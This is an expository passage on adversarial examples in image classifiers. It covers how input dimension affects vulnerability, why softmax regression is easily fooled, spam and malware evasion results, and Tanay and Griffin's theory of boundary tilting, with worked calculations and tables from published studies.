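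They then proved that randomly initialised deep networks don't meet this condition. Their theorem covers networks built from fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Each ReLU outputs zero for half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The weights have an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to their unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a unit are uncorrelated.
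- Every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output.

Standard initialisation guarantees the conditions on the weights. The assumption about ReLUs is usually a good approximation, and the one about connections holds in convolutional networks except near the edges of the image.

Under these assumptions, the typical size of each entry in a logit's gradient is proportional to 1/√d. The gradient's 2-norm therefore doesn't depend on d, while its 1-norm grows as √d, as does the 1-norm of the loss gradient.

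The proof sums over every path from a pixel to a logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights to the gradient, and on average the paths don't reinforce one another. For a unit with k inputs, multiplying the weight variance of 2/k by the 50% chance that the ReLU is active gives a factor of 1/k. The number of paths multiplies from layer to layer, which cancels these factors except in the first layer, so the average squared size of a gradient entry is 1/d.

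At the start of training, a network is therefore about as steep as a single random weighted sum, however many layers it has. That is far below the worst case that the product of the layers' norms allows. The theorem doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers, or trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

### What survives training

To test whether the effect survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 256 × 256 by copying pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters on each size. The networks were about equally accurate, but after ordinary training, the average 1-norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension. The networks trained on larger images were also more vulnerable to a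 multi-step attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range.

By the averaging argument, equally robust classifiers exist at every image size, so the networks' vulnerability must come from what they learned. It therefore only seems to contradict the result for enlarged MNIST digits, where size made no difference.

A linear classifier shows how this could happen. Suppose it starts with random weights and learns by gradient descent from images made of blocks of identical pixels. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the pixel values, so all the weights within a block change by the same amount. The random differences between them remain, because they have no effect on any training image. But an attacker can change each pixel in a block separately and so exploit those differences. This is a simple case of boundary tilting. A support vector machine penalises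 large weights, which makes the weights within each block equal.

Adversarial training can counteract the effect. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained the networks on examples from a multi-step attack (PGD), vulnerability grew more slowly with image size. With strong enough training the growth stopped, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at all four sizes, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 × 32.

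The researchers also tested pictures whose extra pixels carried real detail. They made a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 pixels and shrank them to get the smaller sizes. With ordinary training, vulnerability again rose with dimension. With PGD training, however, networks achieved a better trade-off on the full-size pictures than on the shrunken ones. More inputs can therefore help a network to be robust if they carry useful information and the training rewards robustness.

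Another test changed the weights directly by using average pooling, which replaces a group of k neighbouring values with their mean. Each value then has a fixed weight of 1/k instead of a random one of about 1/√k. In theory, a network that shrinks its images only by average pooling should have gradients that don't grow with image size. On CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than those that shrank images in other ways, at almost the same accuracy. But they were less robust than the theory predicted, and their gradients grew about tenfold during training.

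Across the CIFAR-10 networks, vulnerability closely followed the average size of the loss gradient, regardless of training method. This supports the view that steepness at the original image is a large part of the problem. It isn't the whole problem, because for the largest enlarged images, the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as in its surroundings, so the loss became steeper as the attack moved away.

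### Photographs at several resolutions

Other theoretical work links dimension to adversarial examples without assuming linearity. Shafahi and colleagues considered points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. In 784 dimensions, if the wrong answers cover at least half of the sphere, at least 98.7% of points are either wrong already or within a distance of 0.1 of a wrong answer. This holds whether the classifier's boundary is flat or highly curved.

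However, photographs are not spread evenly through the space of possible images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of that space each class takes up, and found that the volume shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With these estimates in Shafahi's corresponding formula for images, the guaranteed probability of an adversarial example was below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these pictures.

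They therefore measured the effect of resolution directly by training 192 networks. These covered four architectures, each with no defence or one of three defences, and three tasks: recognising vegetable seeds, recognising food and identifying which of ten AI image generators had made a picture. For each combination, they trained separate networks on images 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They then recorded the mean squared change enough to fool each network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly.

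For the most robust network at each size, this quantity fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the image generators between the smallest and largest sizes. Taking square roots turns these figures into typical changes per value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.4 times |
| Vegetable seeds | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 3.9 times |
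| Image generators | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 4.8 times |

The larger images have 39 times as many inputs. If margins stayed the same, we would expect no reduction with weights of size 1/n and a 6.25-fold reduction with weights of size 1/√n. The most robust networks fall between the two. Some undefended networks did worse, such as ResNet50 on the image generators, which had an 11.5-fold reduction.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when a task depends on weaker cues, as identifying an image generator probably does. That fits the calculation with leaning pixels, in which many inputs let a classifier rely on faint evidence. An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), also found that robustness tended to fall as images grew, although under all but one attack it also fell when images became very small.

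The growing first layer can't be the only reason for the trend. One of the four architectures in the 2026 experiments resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, so its network always receives the same number of inputs. It too became easier to fool as the original pictures got larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

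## How vulnerable is softmax regression, and what does that show?

The logits of softmax regression are exact weighted sums of the input pixels, so an attacker can calculate the smallest change that would make the model misclassify an image instead of searching for it.

### The nearest wrong class

Let c be the correct class, with logit z_c and weights w_c. For a wrong class j to win, the attacker has to close the gap z_c − z_j. This gap is itself a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w_c − w_j, plus a constant. The argument for two classes therefore applies to each pair: a max-norm change of ε can close the gap by at most ε‖w_c − w_j‖₁. If we ignore the limits of the pixel range, class j draws level with the correct class when

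ε = (z_c − z_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖₁.

The attacker calculates this for every wrong class and picks the smallest result. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the formula for a family of norms. For the 2-norm, the divisor is the 2-norm of the weight difference.

The nearest wrong class isn't always the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose the four-pixel classifier receives another picture of a chicken, with pixel values 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

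| Class | Logit | Gap | 1-norm of weight difference | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| Dog | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 6 | 0.2 |
| Cat | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 | 0.125 |

The classifier ranks dog second, but changing the prediction to cat takes a smaller change to the pixels because the weights for chicken and cat differ more. Changing each pixel by 0.125 makes the chicken and cat scores equal at 1.25, while the dog score stays at 0.8.

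### When FGSM picks the wrong direction

FGSM doesn't compare the classes one by one, but follows a gradient that mixes the attacks towards all the wrong classes. To see where the mixture comes from, start with the loss for softmax regression,

loss = −log p_c = −z_c + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K),

where p_c is the probability of the correct class and K is the number of classes. We can find the gradient in three steps:

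1. When the logit of class k rises, the last term rises at the rate e^z_k divided by the sum, which is the probability p_k. The first term falls at the rate 1 when z_c rises.
2. The gradient of each logit with respect to the image is that class's weights. The gradient of the loss is therefore p₁w₁ + … + p_Kw_K − w_c.
3. The probabilities add up to 1, so this equals the sum of p_j(w_j − w_c) over the wrong classes.

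With two classes, the sum has only one term, and p_j doesn't affect that term's signs, so FGSM is exact. With more classes, FGSM can fail completely.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5. The correct class, A, has a constant logit of 1.5. Class B has the logit 3x₁ − 2x₂ and class C has −2x₁ + 3x₂, so both logits start at 0.5 and the two classes are equally probable. The gradient of the loss is therefore proportional to (3, −2) + (−2, 3) = (1, 1), and FGSM brightens both pixels. Even when both are fully white, the logits of B and C reach only 1, and the classifier still predicts A. But raising the first pixel and lowering the second by just over 0.2 each changes the prediction to B.

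An FGSM error rate for softmax regression on ten digits is therefore a lower limit on the error rate that a change of that size can cause. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that deep networks, too, still classified some images correctly on some datasets when FGSM used a very large ε, although curvature could also be responsible in a deep network.

### Distances on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues measured the distortion needed to make six MNIST models misclassify images. Three were softmax regression models with different amounts of weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss. Two were networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped curves. The last was a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs. The distortion is the square root of the mean squared change per pixel, averaged over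 attacks that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero.

| Model | Weight decay | Training error | Test error | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Softmax regression | 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Softmax regression | 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 100 units | 0.00001 or less | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 200 units | 0.00001 or less | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
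| Autoencoder with softmax, 400 units | 0.000001 | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

With light weight decay, softmax regression was about as fragile as the two sigmoid networks. The networks may be slightly more fragile than measured, because their distances are only upper limits, whereas the loss of softmax regression is convex, so the search is exact.

Random noise caused far fewer errors than the adversarial distortion. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, almost five times the adversarial distortion, made the lightly regularised softmax model misclassify only 15.6% of images.

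Heavy weight decay more than doubled the average distortion needed to cause a wrong answer, but error on test digits rose from 7.4% to 20%. The model still had adversarial examples, at an average distortion of 0.14.

### Attacks of a fixed size

Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the size of the change and counted errors. With ε = 0.25, FGSM gave softmax regression an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The maxout network made fewer errors, but its average confidence was higher, at 97.6%.

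They also trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on normal digits and 99% on digits altered with the same ε. FGSM is exact for this model, so no other change within the same max-norm limit would have caused more errors.

Another test used 10,000 images of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. None of them showed a digit, so Goodfellow and colleagues counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 50%. Softmax regression made this error on 59.8% of the images, with an average confidence of 70.8%. A maxout network made it on 98.35%.

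These noise images show another consequence of logits that are linear in the input. If we ignore the biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the gaps between the logits, so a linear model becomes more confident as inputs move away from the data. The noise images have a 2-norm of about 28, roughly three times that of a typical digit. They aren't adversarial examples, because they have no correct class and nobody chose them to fool a particular model.

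### Adversarial training as a penalty on weights

Logistic regression is simple enough to write down adversarial training as a formula. Let m be the margin of a training image, which is positive if the classifier is right. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The worst max-norm change lowers every image's margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))).

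(The version printed in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper has a sign error for one of the two classes.) This resembles an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the weights' 1-norm to the ordinary loss:

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁.

Unlike an L1 penalty, adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, so its effect depends on the size of each image's margin. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 1. As ‖w‖₁ grows, the adversarial loss rises at a rate of 0.27ε for an image with a margin of 2, but only 0.0009ε for an image with a margin of 8. The L1 penalty rises at the rate λ in both cases. For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues described the L1 penalty as more "worst case" than adversarial training.

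However, the adversarial penalty can't always fade. The max-norm distance from an image to the boundary is m/‖w‖₁. If this distance exceeds ε, scaling up the weights and bias together drives the adversarial loss towards zero. When it is less than ε, larger weights increase the loss, and the penalty keeps its full strength. With ε = 0.25, 99% of the 3s and 7s started with a distance below ε. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that when a model already underfits its data, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

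An L1 penalty is still a sensible defence for a linear model. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) revisits a result of Ben-Tal and colleagues for data that a flat boundary can separate. The linear classifier that best resists max-norm changes has the smallest 1-norm of weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This is because, by the distance formula, a margin of 1 guarantees a distance of at least 1/‖w‖₁ from the boundary.

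With several classes, the L1 penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do. It adds up the weights of every class, as though an attacker could do the maximum damage to every logit at once, but a single change usually can't align with all the weight vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the penalty overestimates the damage even more for deep networks. When they applied it to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the training error above 5%, while smaller coefficients gave no benefit. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

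Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, repeated the test on 3s and 7s to challenge the linearity hypothesis. In one version, they set the initial weights to the average 3 minus the average 7 and trained with weight decay. In others, they started from random weights and used a much stronger penalty on either the squared weights or their 1-norm.

| Logistic regression on 3s and 7s | Error without an attack | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
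|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average digits as starting weights, weight decay | 4% | 59% |
| Random starting weights, strong weight decay | About 4% | 64% |
| Random starting weights, strong L1 penalty | About 4% | 43% |

An L1 penalty about ten times stronger cut the error under attack to 25%. But Galloway and colleagues warned against judging a model by its score at a single perturbation size, because a defence can overfit to one kind of attack.

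### Is a change of 0.25 too large?

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. It covers the digit and its background with a plainly visible grey pattern. That seems much more noticeable than the imperceptible changes that made adversarial examples famous.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in their defence that the digits are essentially black and white and still readable after the attack, so a classifier should cope with changes that leave each pixel closer to its original value than to the opposite one. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would undo most of the attack.

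This is a good defence of the altered digits as adversarial examples, which only need to keep their true class. But it doesn't support their opening argument for linearity, the argument from precision, in which each pixel changes by less than 1/255. Szegedy and colleagues' distances imply much larger changes for softmax regression on MNIST. The largest change to any pixel can't be smaller than the root-mean-square change, so even for their most fragile softmax model, the average digit needs a max-norm change of at least 0.062, or about 16 steps of 1/255.

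The altered digits may not always be readable either. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the FGSM pattern for 3s and 7s had no recognisable connection to either digit. Galloway and colleagues replied that using only the gradient's sign hides the connection, because pixels near the border change as much as those in the middle, even though the border pixels' weights are almost zero. When they attacked their own model with the gradient itself, with the same limit of 0.25 per pixel, the average 3 was clearly visible in altered 7s, and the average 7 in altered 3s. They considered these images ambiguous even to people. If so, some of that model's errors at 0.25 may be reasonable answers to unclear images.

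### Why a linear model can't be flat near its training images

Goodfellow and colleagues thought it was misleading to single out deep networks for criticism, because deep networks can at least represent functions that resist adversarial examples. A linear model's logits have the same gradient everywhere, so they could be constant around one training image only if every weight were zero. The model would then give every image the same logits.

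A network with hidden layers can compute a function that is flat around each training image and steep in between. According to the universal approximation theorem, one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a function that resists adversarial examples, and ordinary training doesn't optimize for that resistance.

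With a single input, being flat has little effect on robustness. If the training points are x = 0 and x = 1, one from each class, a straight line and an S-shaped curve can both put the boundary at 0.5, as far as possible from either point. With many inputs, flatness stops small changes from adding up. If a classifier rounds every pixel before computing its weighted sum, and every pixel starts at exactly 0 or 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 has no effect. Softmax regression can't learn to round its inputs because rounding is non-linear.

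Linear models also face a limit that comes from the data. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, no accurate linear classifier can be robust if the averages of the two classes are close together. The reason is easiest to see for two equally common classes and a classifier that makes no errors:

1. The average distance from the boundary for the first class is (w · μ₁ + b)/‖w‖, where μ₁ is the average image of that class.
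2. For the second class it is −(w · μ₂ + b)/‖w‖.
3. The biases cancel when we add the two distances, leaving w · (μ₁ − μ₂)/‖w‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖.

So the average distance from an image to the boundary can't be more than half the distance between the class averages. A curved boundary doesn't have this limit. For example, if one class surrounds the other, their averages can coincide even though every image is far from the other class.

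### Spam, malware and photographs

Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that the 2004 attacks on spam filters targeted linear classifiers, whose vulnerability was known before 2010.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested a maximum entropy filter, which is logistic regression under another name. It had almost 290,000 features, mostly words, and was trained on 500,000 emails labelled by Hotmail users. An attacker disguised spam by adding words that the filter associated with legitimate email.

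| What the attacker could do | Added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through |
|---|---|
| Compare public word lists, without testing the filter | 149 |
| Send about 4,300 test emails | 20 |
| Send about 69,000 test emails | 9 |

The attacker needed 60% to 100% more words against a filter trained with a stronger preference for small weights, which works like heavier weight decay.

This failure differs from the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. A single feature of the filter had enough weight to provide 63% of the score change that a typical blocked email needed to get through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that when changes to continuous features are penalized in proportion to their size, the attack on a linear classifier with the lowest total penalty alters only the feature with the most weight per unit of penalty. A max-norm attack instead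 gains by changing every input, however small its weight.

The same defence can have opposite effects on the two attacks. Biggio and Roli describe early proposals to spread a spam filter's weights more evenly, so that a spammer has to alter more words. But among weight vectors with the same 2-norm, those whose weights all have equal magnitude have the largest 1-norm, which helps a max-norm attacker most.

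Linear models don't need thousands of inputs to be vulnerable either. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) describes attacks on malicious-PDF detectors whose inputs were counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any. After 5 to 10 additions, a linear support vector machine almost always missed the malware, whatever its regularisation setting. The attack usually added the same keyword repeatedly.

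Andrej Karpathy's 2015 blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* extends the evidence to colour photographs. Karpathy shrank 1.2 million ImageNet pictures to 64 × 64 pixels and trained softmax regression on them. To make the classifier label a picture as a goldfish, he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the picture. With little regularisation, the altered pictures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, yet the classifier gave the wrong class a confidence of 100%. With strong regularisation, the changes had to be more noticeable.

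This removes the doubt about visibility, but the classifier was very inaccurate. At best it labeled 3% of pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The version hardest to fool got 1.6%. Most of these pictures wouldn't count as adversarial examples under a definition that requires the classifier to label the original correctly.

### What this implies for deep networks

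These results show that neither depth nor non-linearity is necessary for adversarial examples. The non-linear explanation can hold only for deep networks, or as one cause among several.

The vulnerability of softmax regression shows that adversarial examples don't require non-linearity, but not that linearity causes them in deep networks. To explain those too, the linearity hypothesis must also assume that a deep network's logits stay close to linear over the distance an attack covers.

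Karpathy argued that deep networks inherit the flaw of linear operations because they consist largely of them. But the activation functions between those operations can make the whole function arbitrarily non-linear, and he accepted that deep networks are highly non-linear overall. Only measurements on trained networks can show how close to linear they are near real images.

Security research from the same period shows that guessing a model's robustness from its form can be misleading. In 2013, while Szegedy and colleagues suspected that non-linearity made networks fragile, Šrndić and Laskov thought it had made their malware detector robust. Their strongest attack had fooled a non-linear support vector machine on only 0.025% of malicious files. Biggio and Roli say this belief was wrong, because the attack suited linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues fooled non-linear support vector machines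 by following the gradient, though these were somewhat harder to fool than linear ones. Their neural networks at first seemed much more robust, but only because the attack stalled where the gradient was almost zero. The attack worked much better when they also made the altered files more like legitimate ones.

The similar distortions that Szegedy and colleagues found for softmax regression and the sigmoid networks don't settle the question either. We would expect them if the networks were nearly linear, but both kinds of model learned from the same digits, so the data could have made them equally fragile for different reasons. The networks also made less than a quarter as many errors on normal digits, and the distortions don't show whether the changes look alike.

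Linearity doesn't fully explain adversarial examples, even in linear models. The classifiers tested on 3s and 7s all had 784 inputs and a linear score, but the same attack fooled one of them 99% of the time and another 43% of the time. Since they had the same input dimension and were all linear, the difference must come from their learned weights.

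## Which linear classifiers resist adversarial examples?

Tanay and Griffin argued that linearity can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples, because some linear classifiers have none. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that a linear model "can" have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, but also that linear behaviour in many dimensions is "sufficient" to cause them. Tanay and Griffin rejected the second, stronger statement. They argued that adversarial examples depend on how the classifier's boundary tilts relative to the data.

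### A linear classifier with nothing to exploit

They created two classes of 100-by-100-pixel images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class made no mistakes on new images. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and nearly equal across the right half.

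Suppose an attacker takes a black image and changes its pixels in proportion to these weights, which lightens the right half. When the image reaches the boundary, the right half is mid-grey, and a person couldn't tell which class it belongs to either. If the attacker continues until the classifier is as confident in the new class as it was in the old one, the right half turns white. The image then belongs to the new class, so the classifier is correct.

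These images have 10,000 inputs, almost 13 times as many as an MNIST digit, yet a max-norm attacker has to change pixels by half the range from black to white. Tanay and Griffin admitted that the example is very artificial, but one counterexample is enough to show that a linear score and many inputs don't guarantee adversarial examples.

### Visible and invisible changes

Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear classifiers on MNIST suffer from the same problem as deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown altered digits that fooled logistic regression and an altered photograph that fooled GoogLeNet. The changes to the digits are visible and form broad, smooth patches, which Tanay and Griffin recognised as roughly the average 3 minus the average 7. The change to the photograph is too faint to see and has the pattern of fine random noise. They argued that image size couldn't explain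 the difference, because enlarging the digits had not made the changes less visible.

This comparison varies both the images and the model, so it can't show that linear models have only a weaker kind of adversarial example. Barely noticeable changes to an image were enough to change the prediction of Karpathy's softmax regression on ImageNet, although it rarely classified photographs correctly. Tanay and Griffin themselves later produced faint, noise-like adversarial changes for a linear classifier by letting its boundary tilt.

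### Measuring the lean with mirror images

They measured how far a boundary leans by comparing it with that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. This classifier's boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them. Its weights are one average minus the other.

They also needed a way to treat large and small changes alike. An image x lies at a signed distance d(x) = c · x + c₀ from a flat boundary, where c is the list of weights, scaled to length 1, and c₀ is the bias. The mirror image of x is

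x − 2d(x)c.

An image's mirror image lies equally far from the boundary on the other side, so the classifier gives it the opposite label with the same confidence. Under Tanay and Griffin's strict definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples only if the mirror images of each class are exactly the images of the other class. The black and white images pass this test because mirroring swaps black for white and leaves the noise unchanged. Real classes almost never pass, so it is more useful to measure how badly a classifier fails.

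Let i and j be the average images of the two classes, and let m be the mirror image of i. Tanay and Griffin defined the strength of the adversarial examples as

arctan(‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖).

If m lands on j, the strength is zero. If i lies almost on the boundary, m almost coincides with it, and the strength approaches a right angle. When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, the strength has a simple meaning:

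1. Let r be the distance from the midpoint to either average, and let θ be the angle between the classifier's weights and the nearest-centroid weights.
2. The average i lies r cos θ from the boundary, so ‖i − m‖ = 2r cos θ.
3. The points i, m and j form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is 2r, so ‖j − m‖ = 2r sin θ.
4. The ratio is tan θ, so the strength is θ itself.

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, turned this angle into a distance. For two classes of equal size, the average distance from the images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

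½‖j − i‖ cos θ.

The upper limit for an accurate linear classifier is half the gap between the averages, and the cosine is the fraction of that limit the classifier achieves.

| Angle from the nearest-centroid classifier | Share of the greatest possible average distance |
|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 45° | 71% |
| 81° | 16% |
| 89° | 1.7% |

### Leaning without losing accuracy

A classifier's boundary can tilt far without causing more errors if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. This is called boundary tilting. In the black and white images, for example, all the pixels in an image's right half have the same value, so no image has a checkerboard pattern there. Suppose we replace the equal weights of 1 with weights that alternate between 101 and −99. The average weight is still 1, so every real image gets the same score as before, and the classifier is still perfect.

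An attacker can now get a black image classified as white by brightening every second pixel in the right half (those with a weight of 101) by 0.01. This change is too small to notice, whereas the original classifier required a change of 0.5. The new weights are at an angle of 89.4° to the nearest-centroid weights. The task, the number of pixels and the linearity of the score are the same as before.

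Tanay and Griffin calculated what happens when the data do vary slightly in the direction of the tilt. They assumed a normal distribution, with a variance of 1 in the original direction and one-millionth in the other. They then tilted the boundary from 10% of a right angle to 90%, or from 9° to 81°. The share of the data that changes class is

(arctan(0.001 × tan 81°) − arctan(0.001 × tan 9°)) / π,

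where 0.001 is the square root of the ratio of the variances. This comes to (0.0063 − 0.0002)/π, or about 0.2%.

The same tilt brings the boundary 6.3 times closer to the data, since cos 9° is 6.3 times cos 81°. A tilt to 89.4° would bring it 100 times closer and reclassify about 3% of the data. This share shrinks as the data vary less in the chosen direction, and it is zero if they don't vary in that direction at all.

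A boundary tilted in this way separates the classes well where there are data, but passes close to them in regions without data. Random noise rarely points directly toward the boundary. Tilting therefore explains the same puzzle as Szegedy and colleagues' pockets of wrong answers, even when the boundary is completely flat.

### Why training tilts the boundary

Knowing that a classifier could tilt doesn't explain why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting, and tested this by replacing 5% of the black and white images with pure noise. Half of these noise images will fall on the wrong side of any sensible boundary, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%.

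| Support vector machine | Training error | Angle, as a share of a right angle | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With regularisation | 2.2% | 0.032 | Very weak |
| Without regularisation | 0% | 0.97 | Barely perceptible noise |

Without regularisation, the classifier used a direction that happened to separate the noise images in the training set. That direction was useless for new images, but using it put the boundary very close to all the ordinary images.

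In their follow-up, Tanay and Griffin explain the role of regularisation using the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖. In logistic regression, the loss for an image at distance d on the correct side of the boundary is log(1 + e^(−‖w‖d)). Regularisation by weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small. Suppose there are ten training images and two possible boundaries. The first puts nine images on the correct side at a distance of 1 and one on the wrong side at a distance of 0.1. The second puts all ten on the correct side, but only at a distance of 0.1.

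| Length of the weights | Average loss, first boundary | Average loss, second boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.00005 |

With short weights, the loss falls almost in proportion to distance for every image, so training leads to a boundary far from most of them. When the weights are long, images on the correct side add almost nothing to the loss, so training mainly reduces the loss on misclassified images. The resulting boundary corrects a single image but has an average distance of 0.1 instead of 0.89. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, behaves the same way at both extremes.

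Tanay and Griffin also trained support vector machines on MNIST 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation. As regularisation weakened, the angle rose from about 4° to 83°. By the cosine formula, this brings the boundary about eight times closer to the average image.

The weights changed in character too. With the strongest regularisation they looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. At the next three settings, they leaned mainly towards directions in which the digits vary a lot, and they still looked smooth. At the three weakest settings, they leaned towards directions of low variance and looked like random noise. The training error approached zero at these settings, while the test error rose. The boundary never tilted in directions where the digits don't vary at all, because tilting there can't correct any training image. (As with the enlarged images, random starting weights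 can still cause such a tilt.)

The lowest test error came at the middle setting, where the boundary was already tilted considerably. Some tilt therefore improves accuracy, and the most robust linear classifier isn't the most accurate one. The follow-up found the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness across all pairs of MNIST digits, testing 81 strengths of regularisation on each. The strength of the adversarial examples varied between pairs, and they were more of a problem for 7s and 9s, which are hard to separate, than for 0s and 1s.

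Regularisation helped only when Tanay and Griffin applied it to the pixels themselves. They tried two standard ways of rescaling the data first, each with the regularisation that gave the best accuracy:

- **Pixelwise normalisation** puts all pixels on a common scale. This magnifies pixels near the edge of the image that hardly ever change. The test error was only 1.2%, but the angle was 0.95 of a right angle, and an attacker could change the answer without touching the digit.
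- **PCA whitening** finds independent directions of variation and gives them all the same variance. The test error was 1.5%, and the angle was indistinguishable from a right angle. Changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool the classifier. This extreme figure is partly an artefact, because rounding errors had created tiny variations in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them.

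Both classifiers were linear, accurate and regularised. A penalty on large weights therefore doesn't always make a classifier robust. It discourages tilting only if its scale for weights matches the attacker's scale for changes.

### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin sorted adversarial examples for linear classifiers by what the tilt achieves:

| Type | Tilt of the boundary | Effect of the tilt |
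|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the nearest-centroid classifier) | – |
| 1 | Up to that of the most accurate linear classifier | Can improve accuracy |
| 2 | Beyond that of the most accurate linear classifier | Loses robustness for nothing |

Among equally accurate linear classifiers, the one whose boundary tilts least separates type 1 from type 2. Tanay and Griffin attributed types 0 and 1 to the limited range of functions a linear model can represent, and type 2 to overfitting.

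Tanay and Griffin conjectured that adversarial examples for deep networks are of type 2, produced by a non-linear version of boundary tilting. The paper doesn't test this. Its only evidence is that both kinds of adversarial change are faint, fine-grained and meaningless to people, but different causes could produce that appearance. Szegedy and colleagues' transfer results were also evidence against simple overfitting. If the conjecture is right, better regularisation might solve the problem, but Tanay and Griffin said they didn't know how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

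### When the classes have similar averages

A boundary with no tilt can still be fragile. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, published a year before the tilting paper, attributes fragility to classifiers being too inflexible for their task. Its main example is a set of images that each contain one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones.

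For two-by-two-pixel images with a = 0.05, the pixels of a vertical image add up to 2.2, and those of a horizontal image to 1.8. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by checking whether the sum is above 2. But lowering each pixel of a vertical image by just over 0.05 changes the classifier's answer, though the line is still plainly vertical. This change has a 2-norm of about 0.1.

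The class averages are 0.2 apart, so no accurate linear classifier can do better than 0.1. This classifier reaches that limit because it is the nearest-centroid classifier. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, its adversarial examples are of type 0. Reducing *a* brings the averages closer together and can make even the best linear classifier arbitrarily fragile.

A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead. If x₁ and x₂ are the pixels in the left column and x₃ and x₄ those in the right, it computes

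x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄.

The first two products compare pixels in the same column, and the last two compare pixels in the same row. The result is 1 for every vertical image and −1 for every horizontal one, whatever the value of a. Changing the classifier's answer takes a perturbation of length 0.71, about seven times as long, which visibly alters the line.

The paper also gives a limit for linear classifiers that make some errors. With two equally common classes and no bias term, the average distance to the boundary can't exceed

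½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 2MR,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages, R is the error rate and M is the length of the longest possible input. The second term is there because a classifier can always gain robustness by giving up accuracy. One that gives every image the same label, for example, is impossible to fool.

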